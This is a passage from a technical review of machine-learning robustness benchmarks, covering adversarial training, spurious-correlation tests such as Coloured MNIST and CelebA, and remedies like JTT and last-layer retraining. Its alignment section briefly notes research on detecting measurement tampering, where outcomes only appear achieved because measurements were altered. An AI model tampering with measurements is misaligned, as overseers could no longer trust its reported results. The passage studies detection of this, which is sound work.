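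They then trained real networks by generating each kind of attack for every training image and using whichever did the most damage. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained to resist several kinds of attack were usually 5 to 10 points less accurate than networks trained to resist one. An MNIST network trained against attacks in all three norms did much worse. It seemed robust to attacks that use gradients, but attacks that do not use them reduced its accuracy to 52%.

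The thresholds that make MNIST easy to defend caused much of this failure. A network trained against L-infinity attacks learns features that mask the gradients that L1 and L2 attacks use, so during training those attacks fail to find the most useful examples. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that "MNIST should not be abandoned as a benchmark just yet", because a method that fails on so simple a dataset may also fail on a more complex one.

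The argument is reasonable, but a method can also fail on MNIST because of the shortcut that thresholds offer there. Photographs offer no comparable shortcut, so the same method could do better on them. However, the broader problem that robustness to one kind of attack may not extend to others also appears with photographs. Nie and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks that classifies 49.0% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 19.2% under L2 attacks and 4.8% under attacks that bend the image slightly. Schott and colleagues had found the same kind of weakness on MNIST a few years earlier, with far less computation.

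MNIST also makes it easy to see how a classifier can become too stable. One example is the rounding model in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, which rounds each pixel to black or white. If an attacker who can change each pixel by just under 0.5 draws a grey bar across the top of a 1, people may read it as a 7. The classifier rounds the bar back to the black background and still answers 1, which is scored as correct in the test.

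The same attacker could also raise the whole background to 0.49 and lower the strokes to 0.51. A person would barely see the digit against the grey, but the classifier would still classify it correctly. A high score at such a budget shows that the classifier is consistent, but not that it recognises digits the way people do.

This problem depends on the budget as much as on the dataset. A change of 8/255 rarely alters what a photograph shows, but it can matter more in a faint medical image. Teymourian and colleagues lowered the budget to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, partly to avoid accidentally changing a cell's true class. On MNIST, where the usual budget is 0.3, researchers should inspect some of the attacked digits before counting every unchanged answer as correct.

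## Spurious-correlation tests with coloured digits and celebrity faces

Tests for spurious correlations measure how well a model performs when a spurious cue no longer helps predict the label, without involving an attacker. Researchers usually run them on coloured MNIST digits or CelebA faces.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced Coloured MNIST in 2019, and Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, follow their recipe. They give the label 0 to the digits 0 to 4 and the label 1 to the digits 5 to 9, and then flip each label with a probability of 25%. Next they tint each digit to match its label, green for 0 and red for 1, but they use the wrong colour for 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images. A classifier could follow either of two simple rules:

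| Rule | Correct in training | Correct at test |
|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% |
| Go by colour | 90% | 10% |

Combining the shape and colour rules doesn't improve training accuracy over using colour alone. The two rules give different labels for 30% of the training images, and colour is right for three-quarters of those. A network that ignores shape has therefore found the most accurate classifier for the training data, and only someone who knows that the task is about digits can call colour spurious.

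The flipped labels also limit a classifier that uses only shape to an expected test accuracy of at most 75%. A classifier that scores clearly higher must be using the reversed colours.

With ordinary training (ERM), Pal and colleagues got a test accuracy of about 10% in some experiments and 27.3% in another. When colour matched the label in only 70% of the training images, making it a weaker predictor than shape, ordinary training reached 66.7%. Colour alone would have given at most 30%. The network seems to rely on colour once colour predicts the label better than shape does, but two settings are too few to show exactly when that change happens.

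### Blond hair in CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues popularised the CelebA task of detecting blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. The training set has about 162,770 images. In *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) count 22,880 images of blond women and only 1,387 of blond men. The other 138,500 or so are split almost evenly between women and men who are not blond. A model could misclassify every image of a blond man and lose less than one percentage point of training accuracy.

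The test set is similarly lopsided:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 9,767 | 7,535 |
| Blond | 2,480 | 180 |

Yazdan Parast and colleagues report that ordinary training gives an average accuracy of 96.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 42.2%. If the worst group is the blond men, the model misclassified 104 of the 180. It made about 800 errors across all 19,962 images, so its accuracy on everyone else must have been 96.5%. Had it misclassified all 180 blond men, its average accuracy would still have been 95.6%.

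Such a small group also makes the score coarse, since each blond man accounts for more than half a percentage point. In the same comparison, three of the better methods have worst-group accuracies of 85.8%, 88.3% and 89.3%. If blond men are still the worst group, the highest of these scores represents only about six more men classified correctly than the lowest. If the test set had contained a different 180 blond men, a score of 85% could easily have been three points higher or lower.

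The counts also show that gender is a much weaker cue in CelebA than colour is in Coloured MNIST, where a network can do well on the training data without using shape. Only 2% of the men in the CelebA test set are blond, but so are only 20% of the women. A classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right 50% of the time, while always answering "not blond" would be right 87% of the time. No network can do well on CelebA without using the hair. Gender is useful only in combination with it, for instance when the lighting makes the hair colour doubtful and the model predicts "not blond" because the face is a man's.

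### Why a network prefers one cue to another

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain such preferences with two properties of a cue. Its predictivity is how often it gives the right label in training, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary them separately, they made artificial data in which each example has a shortcut value *z*<sub>s</sub> and a core value *z*<sub>c</sub>. The sign of each value matches the label with a chosen probability, which is its predictivity. The network receives

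$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where *w*<sub>s</sub> and *w*<sub>c</sub> are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. The factors α set how strongly each value shows up in the input, and so how available it is.

When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they could favour the more available cue even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data, because some use of a shortcut is reasonable if it carries information. Linear models stayed close to the best classifier, but adding a single hidden layer produced a bias towards the more available cue, and deeper networks were more biased.

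They also derived a rule for a simplified network with one hidden layer. It is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core cue when

$$\alpha_s\,\mu_s>\alpha_c\,\mu_c$$

μ measures how far the cue separates the two classes, and it grows with predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 75% of the time has a μ of 0.67. If the rule applied to Coloured MNIST, shape would have to be 1.9 times as available as colour for a network to rely on it more. Colour is probably the more available cue, because a network can detect it by comparing the total red with the total green, but must combine many pixels to recognise a digit.

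Colour in Coloured MNIST is both more predictive than shape and more available, so we can't tell from a failure there which advantage was responsible. If only 5% of the labels were flipped, shape would be right 95% of the time and colour 90%, so a network that still preferred colour would do so because it is more available.

The availability of a feature in an image depends partly on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that predicted the label, and a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) relied on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. They found something similar in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. Networks recognised birds on unusual backgrounds more often when the birds were larger, or when parts of the background or its colour were missing.

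Their CelebA experiment used attractiveness as the label and smiling as the spurious feature. As smiling became more predictive in training, accuracy on faces where the two cues conflicted fell much more than it would have for the best possible classifier. They conclude that smiling is the more available cue. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the size of the effect and did not vary the availability of smiles directly.

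### One known cue, two classes and an early start

Both tests are easier than most real problems in ways that suit particular methods. Each has two classes and one spurious feature with two values, so there are only four groups to balance. A problem with ten classes and ten kinds of background would have 100 groups, many of them nearly empty. The researcher also knows the spurious feature in advance and can use it to choose a method's settings.

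Some methods depend on the network learning the spurious cue early. JTT, short for "just train twice", trains an ordinary network for a few passes through the data, then trains a second network with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. This works if the first network has learned the cue but not yet the real task, so that its mistakes are mostly images that break the correlation. That condition seems to hold on CelebA, where JTT's worst-group accuracy is 81.1%. Hermann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that helps explain this. When two cues are equally predictive, networks usually favour the one that was easier to read from the untrained network.

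JTT does less well when the condition fails. It raises test accuracy from 27.3% to 61.2% on Pal and colleagues' standard version of Coloured MNIST, but lowers it from 73.8% to 56.3% when colour carries no information, probably because the early mistakes are then mostly images with flipped labels. When colour matches the label in every training image, JTT has no exceptions to find, and both JTT and ordinary training score 0% on reversed colours.

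Pal and colleagues' method, SITAR, still scores 70.3% in that last setting. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers, each of which should control one property, such as the digit's tint or slant. During training it adds noise to these numbers, with the most going to those that correlate most with the label, so the classifier learns to depend on them less. The method assumes that the shortcut correlates with the label more strongly than any part of the real cue. Coloured MNIST fits this assumption very well because its colour is a single property and its labels are noisy.

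The assumption is less safe for photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracies for networks trained directly on pixels, with no exceptions in the training data. Chroma-VAE, an earlier method, also compresses images, but it tries to confine the shortcut to one part of the list and then discards that part.

| | CelebA, blond hair | CelebA, attractiveness | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.5% | 15.3% | 23.9% |
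| Chroma-VAE | 54.4% | 53.1% | 11.2% |
| SITAR | 58.9% | 61.0% | 31.0% |

Compared with ordinary training, Chroma-VAE doubles worst-group accuracy on CelebA's blond-hair task but halves it on Waterbirds. SITAR gains 31 points on blond hair and only 7 on Waterbirds. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the Waterbirds background, which fills much of the picture and varies too much to isolate in a few numbers. SITAR reached 87.3% on Waterbirds when it started from a pretrained network's features, but the training set for that result also included exceptions to the spurious correlation, so the features alone don't explain the improvement.

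### Faults in the CelebA task

A worst-group score depends on the quality of the labels that define the groups. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work which found that CelebA's labels for attributes such as big lips and heavy makeup are inconsistent. They add that nobody knows what standard the dataset's creators used for "male". Hair colour seems to be one of the better labels. On a measure of precision from 0 to 1, their classifiers scored 0.96 for blond hair and 0.80 for wavy hair, which they suspect has inconsistent labels. However, Yazdan Parast and colleagues found that the "not blond" class includes many people who are bald or wearing hats, whose hair colour a classifier can hardly be expected to see.

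Gender isn't the only feature correlated with blond hair. Most blond people in CelebA are women with long hair, and Yazdan Parast and colleagues report that the proportions of long and wavy hair also differ between the two classes. A model could switch from relying on faces to relying on hair length, and results for the four standard groups would not show this directly. The model would make more errors on short-haired blond women, but the average for all blond women would hide them.

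Serianni and colleagues looked for such hidden cues with heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. They scaled each map so that its values add up to 1, and compared a map *A* for one attribute with a map *B* for another:

$$S(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i}A_iB_i}{\sum_{i}\left(\frac{A_i+B_i}{2}\right)^2}$$

The sums run over all positions *i* in the map. The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap. The maps for the 39 other attributes scored between 0.63 (black hair) and 0.94 (lipstick) against the map for "male". Blond hair scored 0.72 and wavy hair 0.65, although the two attributes correlate with gender to about the same degree.

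Serianni and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on subsets in which the correlation with gender was weaker or stronger. The overlap with the "male" map rose and fell with the correlation for wavy hair but hardly changed for blond hair. They suggest that an unlabelled feature connects blond hair with gender, and that methods which rebalance the labelled groups might therefore struggle.

The experiment is a good reason to look for such a feature, but weak evidence that one exists. Heat maps show which parts of an image affect a classifier's output, but not which features it uses there, a limitation that Serianni and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier that compared hair colour with skin tone or eyebrows would also rely on the face, whatever the proportions of men and women. Rebalancing does greatly raise worst-group accuracy, the usual score. Retraining just the last layer of an ordinary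 network on balanced groups brings it to 88.3% on CelebA, but this doesn't show whether the retrained network still uses hair length.

The CelebA task may not test some newer models for reliance on spurious correlations. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, but left CelebA out of their results because CLIP was no less accurate on blond men. They give no figures, so it's hard to know how close the groups were. On Waterbirds, two versions of CLIP had worst-group accuracies of only 44.9% and 34.0%, so spurious cues can still mislead it. CelebA's shortage of blond men probably matters most for models that learn what "blond" means from CelebA. A good CelebA score is weak evidence of how a model trained on millions of other pictures handles spurious correlations.

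### Adding texture to the digits

One way to make plain digits less simple is to give them textures. In *Learning Robust Convolutional Neural Networks with Relevant Feature Focusing via Explanations*, Adachi and Yamaguchi (2022) made Textured MNIST by placing each digit on a 224-by-224-pixel canvas and filling the digit and background with different textures from a collection of photographs. In training, each digit class had its own background texture, except in a chosen share of images with random backgrounds. All test images had random backgrounds.

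When the background always matched the class in training, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet classified 31% of the test digits correctly. With random backgrounds in 20% of the training images, it classified 99.4% correctly. No rate between 0% and 20% was tested, although blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA's training images. When the background always matched the class, accuracy also varied with digit size, from 28% for digits that nearly filled the canvas to 10%, or chance level, for digits 28 pixels wide. This fits Hermann and colleagues' results on size, because a digit that small occupies less than 2% of the canvas.

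*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) covers more cues and some of the missing range of textures. It generates images of MNIST digits with independent control of shape, texture, hue, lightness, size and position. A network learns to recognise three classes of one property, such as three digit shapes, while a second property matches the class in every training image. In the test images, the two properties conflict. The six properties give 30 such ordered pairs.

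A ResNet-18 trained from scratch used position as a shortcut for every other property, but never used texture as a shortcut. When the task was to recognise texture, the network could rely on any of the other five properties instead. Without a shortcut, it recognised texture with 62% accuracy and each of the other properties with at least 99%.

These results seem to contradict those from Textured MNIST, where networks relied heavily on texture, but the two datasets present texture very differently. Textured MNIST spreads it over the whole background, and its network had already been trained on photographs. *DiagViB-6* confines texture to the strokes of a digit, which leave little room for a pattern, and uses networks with no prior training. Prior training also affects the use of other properties. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet used position less often and hue more often. Eulig and colleagues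 point out that they chose the classes for each property arbitrarily, so the ranking does not show which cues networks rely on in general.

The findings about exceptions are more useful. When 5% of the training images broke the link between shape and hue, accuracy on images where the two conflicted rose from 0% to 98%. Once the share reached 10%, texture was the only property that networks still neglected in favour of a shortcut. Exceptions helped much less when they occurred only in other classes. Suppose every school bus in the training images is yellow, while cars and vans come in several colours. A person would infer that colour doesn't define a vehicle and would recognise a red bus. In the equivalent test with digits, networks gained almost nothing from the variety in the other classes, except when the task was to recognise lightness.

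In Coloured MNIST, 10% of the training images break the link between colour and label, but ordinary training still fails. The flipped labels probably explain why the results differ from those on Textured MNIST and *DiagViB-6*. In those two datasets, the real cue always matches the label, so every image that breaks the shortcut is evidence for the real cue. In Coloured MNIST, a quarter of such images also have labels that contradict the digit's shape. A method that succeeds on Coloured MNIST may therefore be good at handling noisy labels as much as at ignoring shortcuts.

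Adding texture to digits does not make them a substitute for photographs. Adachi and Yamaguchi's method penalises a network for attending to anything outside the object. It raised accuracy on Textured MNIST from 31% to 47%, and to 57% in its best version. On photographs of cats and dogs in 37 classes, the baseline scored 92.1% and the method between 91.6% and 92.0%. They explain that the network had already learned to recognise cats and dogs from ImageNet, so there was little to correct. Eulig and colleagues call their own benchmark a necessary diagnosis and say that success on it doesn't prove that a model will generalise to real images.

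### Toy data in alignment research

AI alignment researchers use the same kind of data to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. The company Aligned AI built a benchmark for this called HappyFaces. Its labelled images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". Because the word always matches the expression in these images, a system can't tell from them which of the two it is meant to classify.

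An algorithm tested on HappyFaces therefore has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. It also receives unlabelled images, some of which show a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". A person can then choose between the classifiers by answering a single question about one of these conflicting images. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images that conflict, and a lower mix rate makes the task harder.

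An average score of 75% can mean that neither classifier has learned anything about faces. The test images contain all four combinations in equal numbers, so if both classifiers classify by the word, one scores 100% and the other 50%. Aligned AI's own method reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%.

One critic compared HappyFaces with Waterbirds, where the cue is also strong but has exceptions in the training data, and suggested that removing those exceptions would give an equally difficult dataset with more natural images. Another thought the task was closer to clustering than to generalisation, because an algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, find the two that match the labelled images and build both classifiers from there. A third asked how to stop people from cropping the pictures, since the word and the face occupy different parts of the image. The developers replied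 that HappyFaces was a toy model of the automatic detection of such ambiguities in systems already in use.

A later paper, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), includes versions of Waterbirds and CelebA that remove the exceptions, so the spurious feature always matches the label in training. Its method, ACE, trains two or more classifiers that all fit the labelled images, and then encourages them to disagree on some of the unlabelled ones. Two of the researchers work at Aligned AI.

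With two classifiers, ACE looks for the unlabelled images that the first is most likely to label 0 and the second 1, and for those where the reverse is most likely. It then trains each classifier to be more confident in its answer on those images:

$$L=\frac1k\sum_{i\in T_{01}}\left[\ell_1(0\mid x_i)+\ell_2(1\mid x_i)\right]+\frac1k\sum_{i\in T_{10}}\left[\ell_1(1\mid x_i)+\ell_2(0\mid x_i)\right]$$

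*T*<sub>01</sub> and *T*<sub>10</sub> are the two sets of *k* images, and ℓ<sub>1</sub> and ℓ<sub>2</sub> are the penalties for each classifier when it gives the stated label a low probability. If the user sets the minimum mix rate to 10% and a batch has 100 unlabelled images, *k* is 5, and this part of the training uses only 10 of the 100 images. In this way, small initial differences between the classifiers can grow into two distinct concepts, such as the bird and the background.

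Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with two similar methods on six datasets at mix rates from 10% to 100%. When they set ACE's minimum to 10%, it did best at a true mix rate of 10% and lost accuracy as the rate rose. When they set it to 50%, ACE did best at rates of 50% and above but poorly below that. The user therefore has to know roughly how often the two concepts conflict, or estimate it, and the paper proposes a way to do so. Two of the datasets pair MNIST digits with garments or with CIFAR-10 pictures. The headline comparison averages over all six datasets, so it doesn't show how much of ACE's advantage comes from the simplest images.

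One of the six datasets consists of text, and Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a language-model benchmark for measurement tampering. The task is to distinguish events that really happened from those that only appear to have happened because someone altered the measurements. ACE performed competitively even though it had no access to the untrusted measurements. This is better evidence that the method could be useful for alignment than another success with faces would be, because the method has to separate real events from tampering rather than a printed word from a smile.

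## Spurious-correlation tests with natural images

Coloured MNIST and the CelebA hair task each have one known cue with two values. In an ordinary photograph, the background, nearby objects and surface textures can all be cues to the label at once, and they vary from picture to picture. Several research groups have built tests from such pictures, mostly by pasting or generating an object in a chosen scene. Methods that do well on CelebA often do poorly on these tests, though texture is only one possible reason.

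### More classes, more groups and slower cues

*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced SpuCoAnimals, a dataset of ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. In training, landbirds usually appear on land, waterbirds near water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors, with 20 typical images for every exception. That makes eight groups, twice as many as in CelebA or Waterbirds. A companion dataset, SpuCoSun, has four classes of scene and 16 groups. Its spurious cue is an object that an image generator added, such as a ball in a recreational scene.

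The comparison covers ordinary training and eight other methods, each tuned for worst-group accuracy. The table includes PDE, which uses group labels during training and scored highest on three of the five datasets. The averages weight each group by its share of the training set.

| | Groups | Ordinary training: worst group | Ordinary training: average | PDE: worst group | PDE: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
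| CelebA | 4 | 78.7% | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 80.1% | 97.8% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| UrbanCars | 8 | 56.8% | 96.4% | 84.3% | 92.2% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 8 | 39.0% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 78.7% |
| SpuCoSun | 16 | 29.3% | 96.0% | 67.6% | 77.7% |

PDE's worst-group accuracy is only one or two points below its average accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds, but eight to ten points below on the other three datasets. Joshi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of finding settings that suit many small groups at once. Chance may also contribute, because SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group. If a network's true accuracy were 78% on all 16 groups, its lowest measured score would still typically be about 73%. The images and the networks' pretraining also differ between datasets, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that no one can vary only the number of groups.

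The CelebA baseline, ordinary training, scores a surprisingly high 78.7% on the worst group here, compared with 42.2% in Yazdan Parast and colleagues' experiment. Tuning for the worst group probably explains much of the difference, but it lowers average accuracy to 83.4%, slightly below the 85% that a classifier would get by always predicting "not blond". PDE gains 12 points over this baseline but would seem to gain 49 over the lower one.

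SpuCoSun also tests what happens when networks learn the cue more slowly, which should make JTT and other methods that rely on a network's early mistakes less effective. Joshi and colleagues made two versions of the dataset that differ only in the added objects. The sports equipment is always a golf ball in one version, while in the other it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and networks take longer to learn the cue.

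The varied cue misled ordinary training less, raising its worst-group accuracy from 21.9% to 29.3%, but JTT's fell from 63.5% to 55.8%. A network that has only partly learned the cue classifies some of the exceptions correctly, so JTT treats them as typical images. Of two other methods that infer the groups, SPARE lost four points and EIIL lost none. Coloured MNIST could hardly have revealed this weakness, because its cue consists of two fixed colours.

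### Dogs on the wrong background

Cutting and pasting can leave visible edges, so Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated whole pictures for *Spawrious*. The dataset has 152,064 realistic images of four dog breeds in six places, including a beach, a jungle and snow. The researchers used a captioning model to check that each picture contained a dog.

In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97% of its images in one training set and 87% in another. At test, each breed appears on another breed's usual background. In the many-to-many version, pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow during training, while Labradors and corgis appear in mountains and deserts. At test, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds.

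The many-to-many version allows a shortcut that requires at least four classes, so it cannot occur in Coloured MNIST. A network can use the background to narrow the choice to a pair of breeds, then use the dog's appearance to choose between them. It then needs to learn how a bulldog differs from a dachshund, but not from a corgi.

A network that classified images by background alone would get every test image wrong. With ordinary training, a pretrained ResNet-50 correctly classified 71.3% of test images on the hardest one-to-one split and 58.7% on the hardest many-to-many split. The best of the six methods reached 80.4% and 68.9%. All six scored 98% or 99% on new images with the training backgrounds.

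These scores are low for photographs of dogs, but far above the roughly 10% that models often get on Coloured MNIST after ordinary training. Flipped labels and a lack of pretraining can make Coloured MNIST the harder test, even though its images are much simpler.

The ranking of methods also depends on the network. MMD-AAE, which tries to make the features of different training sets look alike, had the best average of the six methods with a ResNet-18 but did no better than ordinary training with a ResNet-50. Lynch and colleagues chose the difficulty levels by trial, without a theory of what makes one split harder than another. Their images may be less varied than they look, since a single generator made them all from prompts that asked for "cinematic lighting".

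### Two cues at once

A method can also seem to succeed because the test has only one cue to remove. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to check for this. Each picture shows a car in the middle, a background, and another object on the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object. For example, a city car may stand in an alley beside a fire hydrant, and a country car on a forest road beside a cow. The two cues vary independently, so both are wrong in only 0.25% of the images, or about 20 of roughly 8,000.

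The table shows how many points of accuracy a network loses when one or both cues are wrong. Group DRO is a standard method that gives more weight during training to whichever group the network does worst on. It needs labels for the cue to form the groups.

| Method | Cue labels used | Accuracy on the usual mix | Loss, wrong background | Loss, wrong object | Loss, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
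| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With ordinary training, accuracy falls moderately when either the background or the object is misleading, because the other cue still points to the right answer. When both are misleading, accuracy drops to 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Group DRO with background labels makes the network rely less on the background, but more than doubles the accuracy lost when the object is misleading. Using object labels has the reverse effect. Training with background labels would have looked successful on a dataset such as Waterbirds, where only the background varies.

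JTT shows the same pattern without any cue labels in training. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 83% of balanced test pictures and the object in 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When JTT used the mistakes from the first pass, it therefore produced a network that relied less on the background and more on the object than ordinary training would have. Using the mistakes from the second pass had the opposite effect.

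Li and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble, which trains several final layers on the same features. Each layer trains on images with one kind of change, such as a swapped background, and another small classifier sets the weight of each layer's output for a new image. The method has the best results in the table, but it requires knowing the spurious cues and being able to alter them. That is easy in UrbanCars because its images were assembled from separate parts.

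They also tested for the same problem in real photographs, using a cue they had discovered in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks have learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Their ImageNet-W test set adds a similar transparent watermark to every validation image. A ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

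The carton result is good evidence of a shortcut, but the overall drop is harder to interpret. The network's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so mistaking other things for cartons probably explains only part of the 27-point drop. The watermark also covers the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, so some of the drop may come from hiding the object.

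Three versions of CLIP, none trained on ImageNet, also lost about four or five points overall and gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a huge web dataset used to train some CLIP models. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, however, so a gain of 12 points means six more cartons classified correctly.

Reducing a model's reliance on one cue increased its reliance on others much less on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. When Li and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50's last layer on images with altered textures, its accuracy drop on repainted pictures shrank from 69.4 to 64.0 points. The drop from watermarks grew from 25.4 to 25.9 points, and the drop from mismatched backgrounds grew from 5.2 to 5.7. They count any increase as amplification, but differences this small might not recur if the experiment were repeated. A clearer case is SWAG,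 a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. With only its last layer trained on ImageNet, one version classified drawings and other artistic renditions far more accurately than a standard network of the same design, but lost twice as much accuracy when backgrounds no longer matched.

### Retraining only the last layer

In all these tests, a network may have learned to recognise the object and still give the cue too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this on Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy on mismatched test images was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, leaving only the bird visible.

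Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), therefore leaves most of the network alone:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training images.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the learned features into an answer.
3. Collect a small set of images with equal numbers from every group.
4. Train a new last layer on the old network's features for those images.

The new layer is a simple linear classifier, so training it takes minutes. In a balanced set the cue no longer predicts the label, so relying on it does not help the new layer classify the images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as with the best methods that retrain the whole network.

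The gains on ImageNet were smaller. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on repainted pictures from Geirhos and colleagues. On images where shape and texture conflict, the share of the network's choices that followed shape rose from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on repainted pictures had raised it to 81%. Retraining the last layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Retraining it on a mixture of ordinary and repainted pictures gave an accuracy of 74.5%, but only 31% of choices followed shape.

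Retraining the last layer also reduced reliance on backgrounds, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. But when Li and colleagues retrained the last layer with altered backgrounds, the accuracy drop from mismatched backgrounds shrank only from 5.2 to 4.7 points.

These scores measure different things, so a gain of 41 points in worst-group accuracy is not directly comparable with a gain of 13 points in choices that follow shape. Still, training the whole network changes its reliance on texture so much that the last layer cannot be the only problem. The last layer can only use features that the network already has. Separating 1,000 classes takes many more features than telling blond from dark hair, and texture is useful for some of those classes.

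Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues shows how tests on digits can miss this limit. The top half of each image was the cue, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determined the label and was another digit, a garment or a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck. When the cue always matched the label, ordinary training scored 0% on the worst group in all three versions. Training a new last layer recovered high accuracy for digits and garments, but not for photographs. It worked for photographs too when the cue didn't match the label in just 1% of the training images. Someone who had tested only digits and garments might have concluded that the method doesn't need any such images.

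The images used to train the new layer also matter. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that DFR still lost 45 points of accuracy when both cues were wrong, even though it had labels for both. Joshi and colleagues tested DFR on the same dataset and measured a worst-group accuracy of 81.9%, only about 11 points below the average. Joshi's group retrained on separate validation images, while Li's appears to have used the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that training images work less well.

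### How adversarial training can strengthen a cue

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training, which helps a network resist attacks, can also make it rely more on spurious features.

They begin with a linear model that predicts a number by adding up weighted features. Let θ be the list of weights and σ<sub>θ</sub> the typical size of the model's error without an attack. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the average squared error under attack is

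$$L(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\left(c_1\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

where *c*<sub>1</sub> is about 0.80 and *c*<sub>2</sub> about 0.36. The term ε‖θ‖<sub>q</sub> is the furthest an attacker with budget ε can push the prediction. For an L2 attacker, ‖θ‖<sub>q</sub> is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For an L-infinity attacker, it is the sum of their absolute values.

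Suppose a spurious feature always equals the real one in training. A model could put a weight of 1 on the real feature or 0.5 on each. Both give the same predictions, but splitting the weight reduces an L2 attacker's effect from ε to 0.71ε, so adversarial training against that attacker pushes the model to use the spurious feature. Splitting the weight doesn't reduce an L-infinity attacker's effect, because that attacker can change both features fully at once. But if the spurious feature is larger, say three times the real one, the model can make the same predictions with a weight of one third on the spurious feature alone, which cuts the L-infinity attacker's effect to a third.

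Backgrounds can be large features in this sense, since they often fill much of the picture. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten using the L2 norm and ten using L-infinity, and measured how much accuracy each lost when an object's background came from a random class instead of the object's own. Nine of the ten L2 networks lost more than comparable networks with ordinary training, but only five of the ten L-infinity networks did. On Waterbirds, all ten L2 networks and six of the L-infinity networks had a larger accuracy gap between typical and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary networks. The evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds is therefore strong for L2 training and weak for L-infinity training, the usual kind on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

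They also ran an experiment similar to Coloured MNIST on CIFAR-10. They tinted most images of five classes slightly red and most images of the other five slightly green, and kept the same pattern in the test images. The better the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the network was under attack. This gain was up to four times as large as the gain without an attack. High robust accuracy can thus depend partly on a cue that would fail elsewhere, and a test set that preserves the cue won't reveal this dependence.

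### Whether the benchmarks agree

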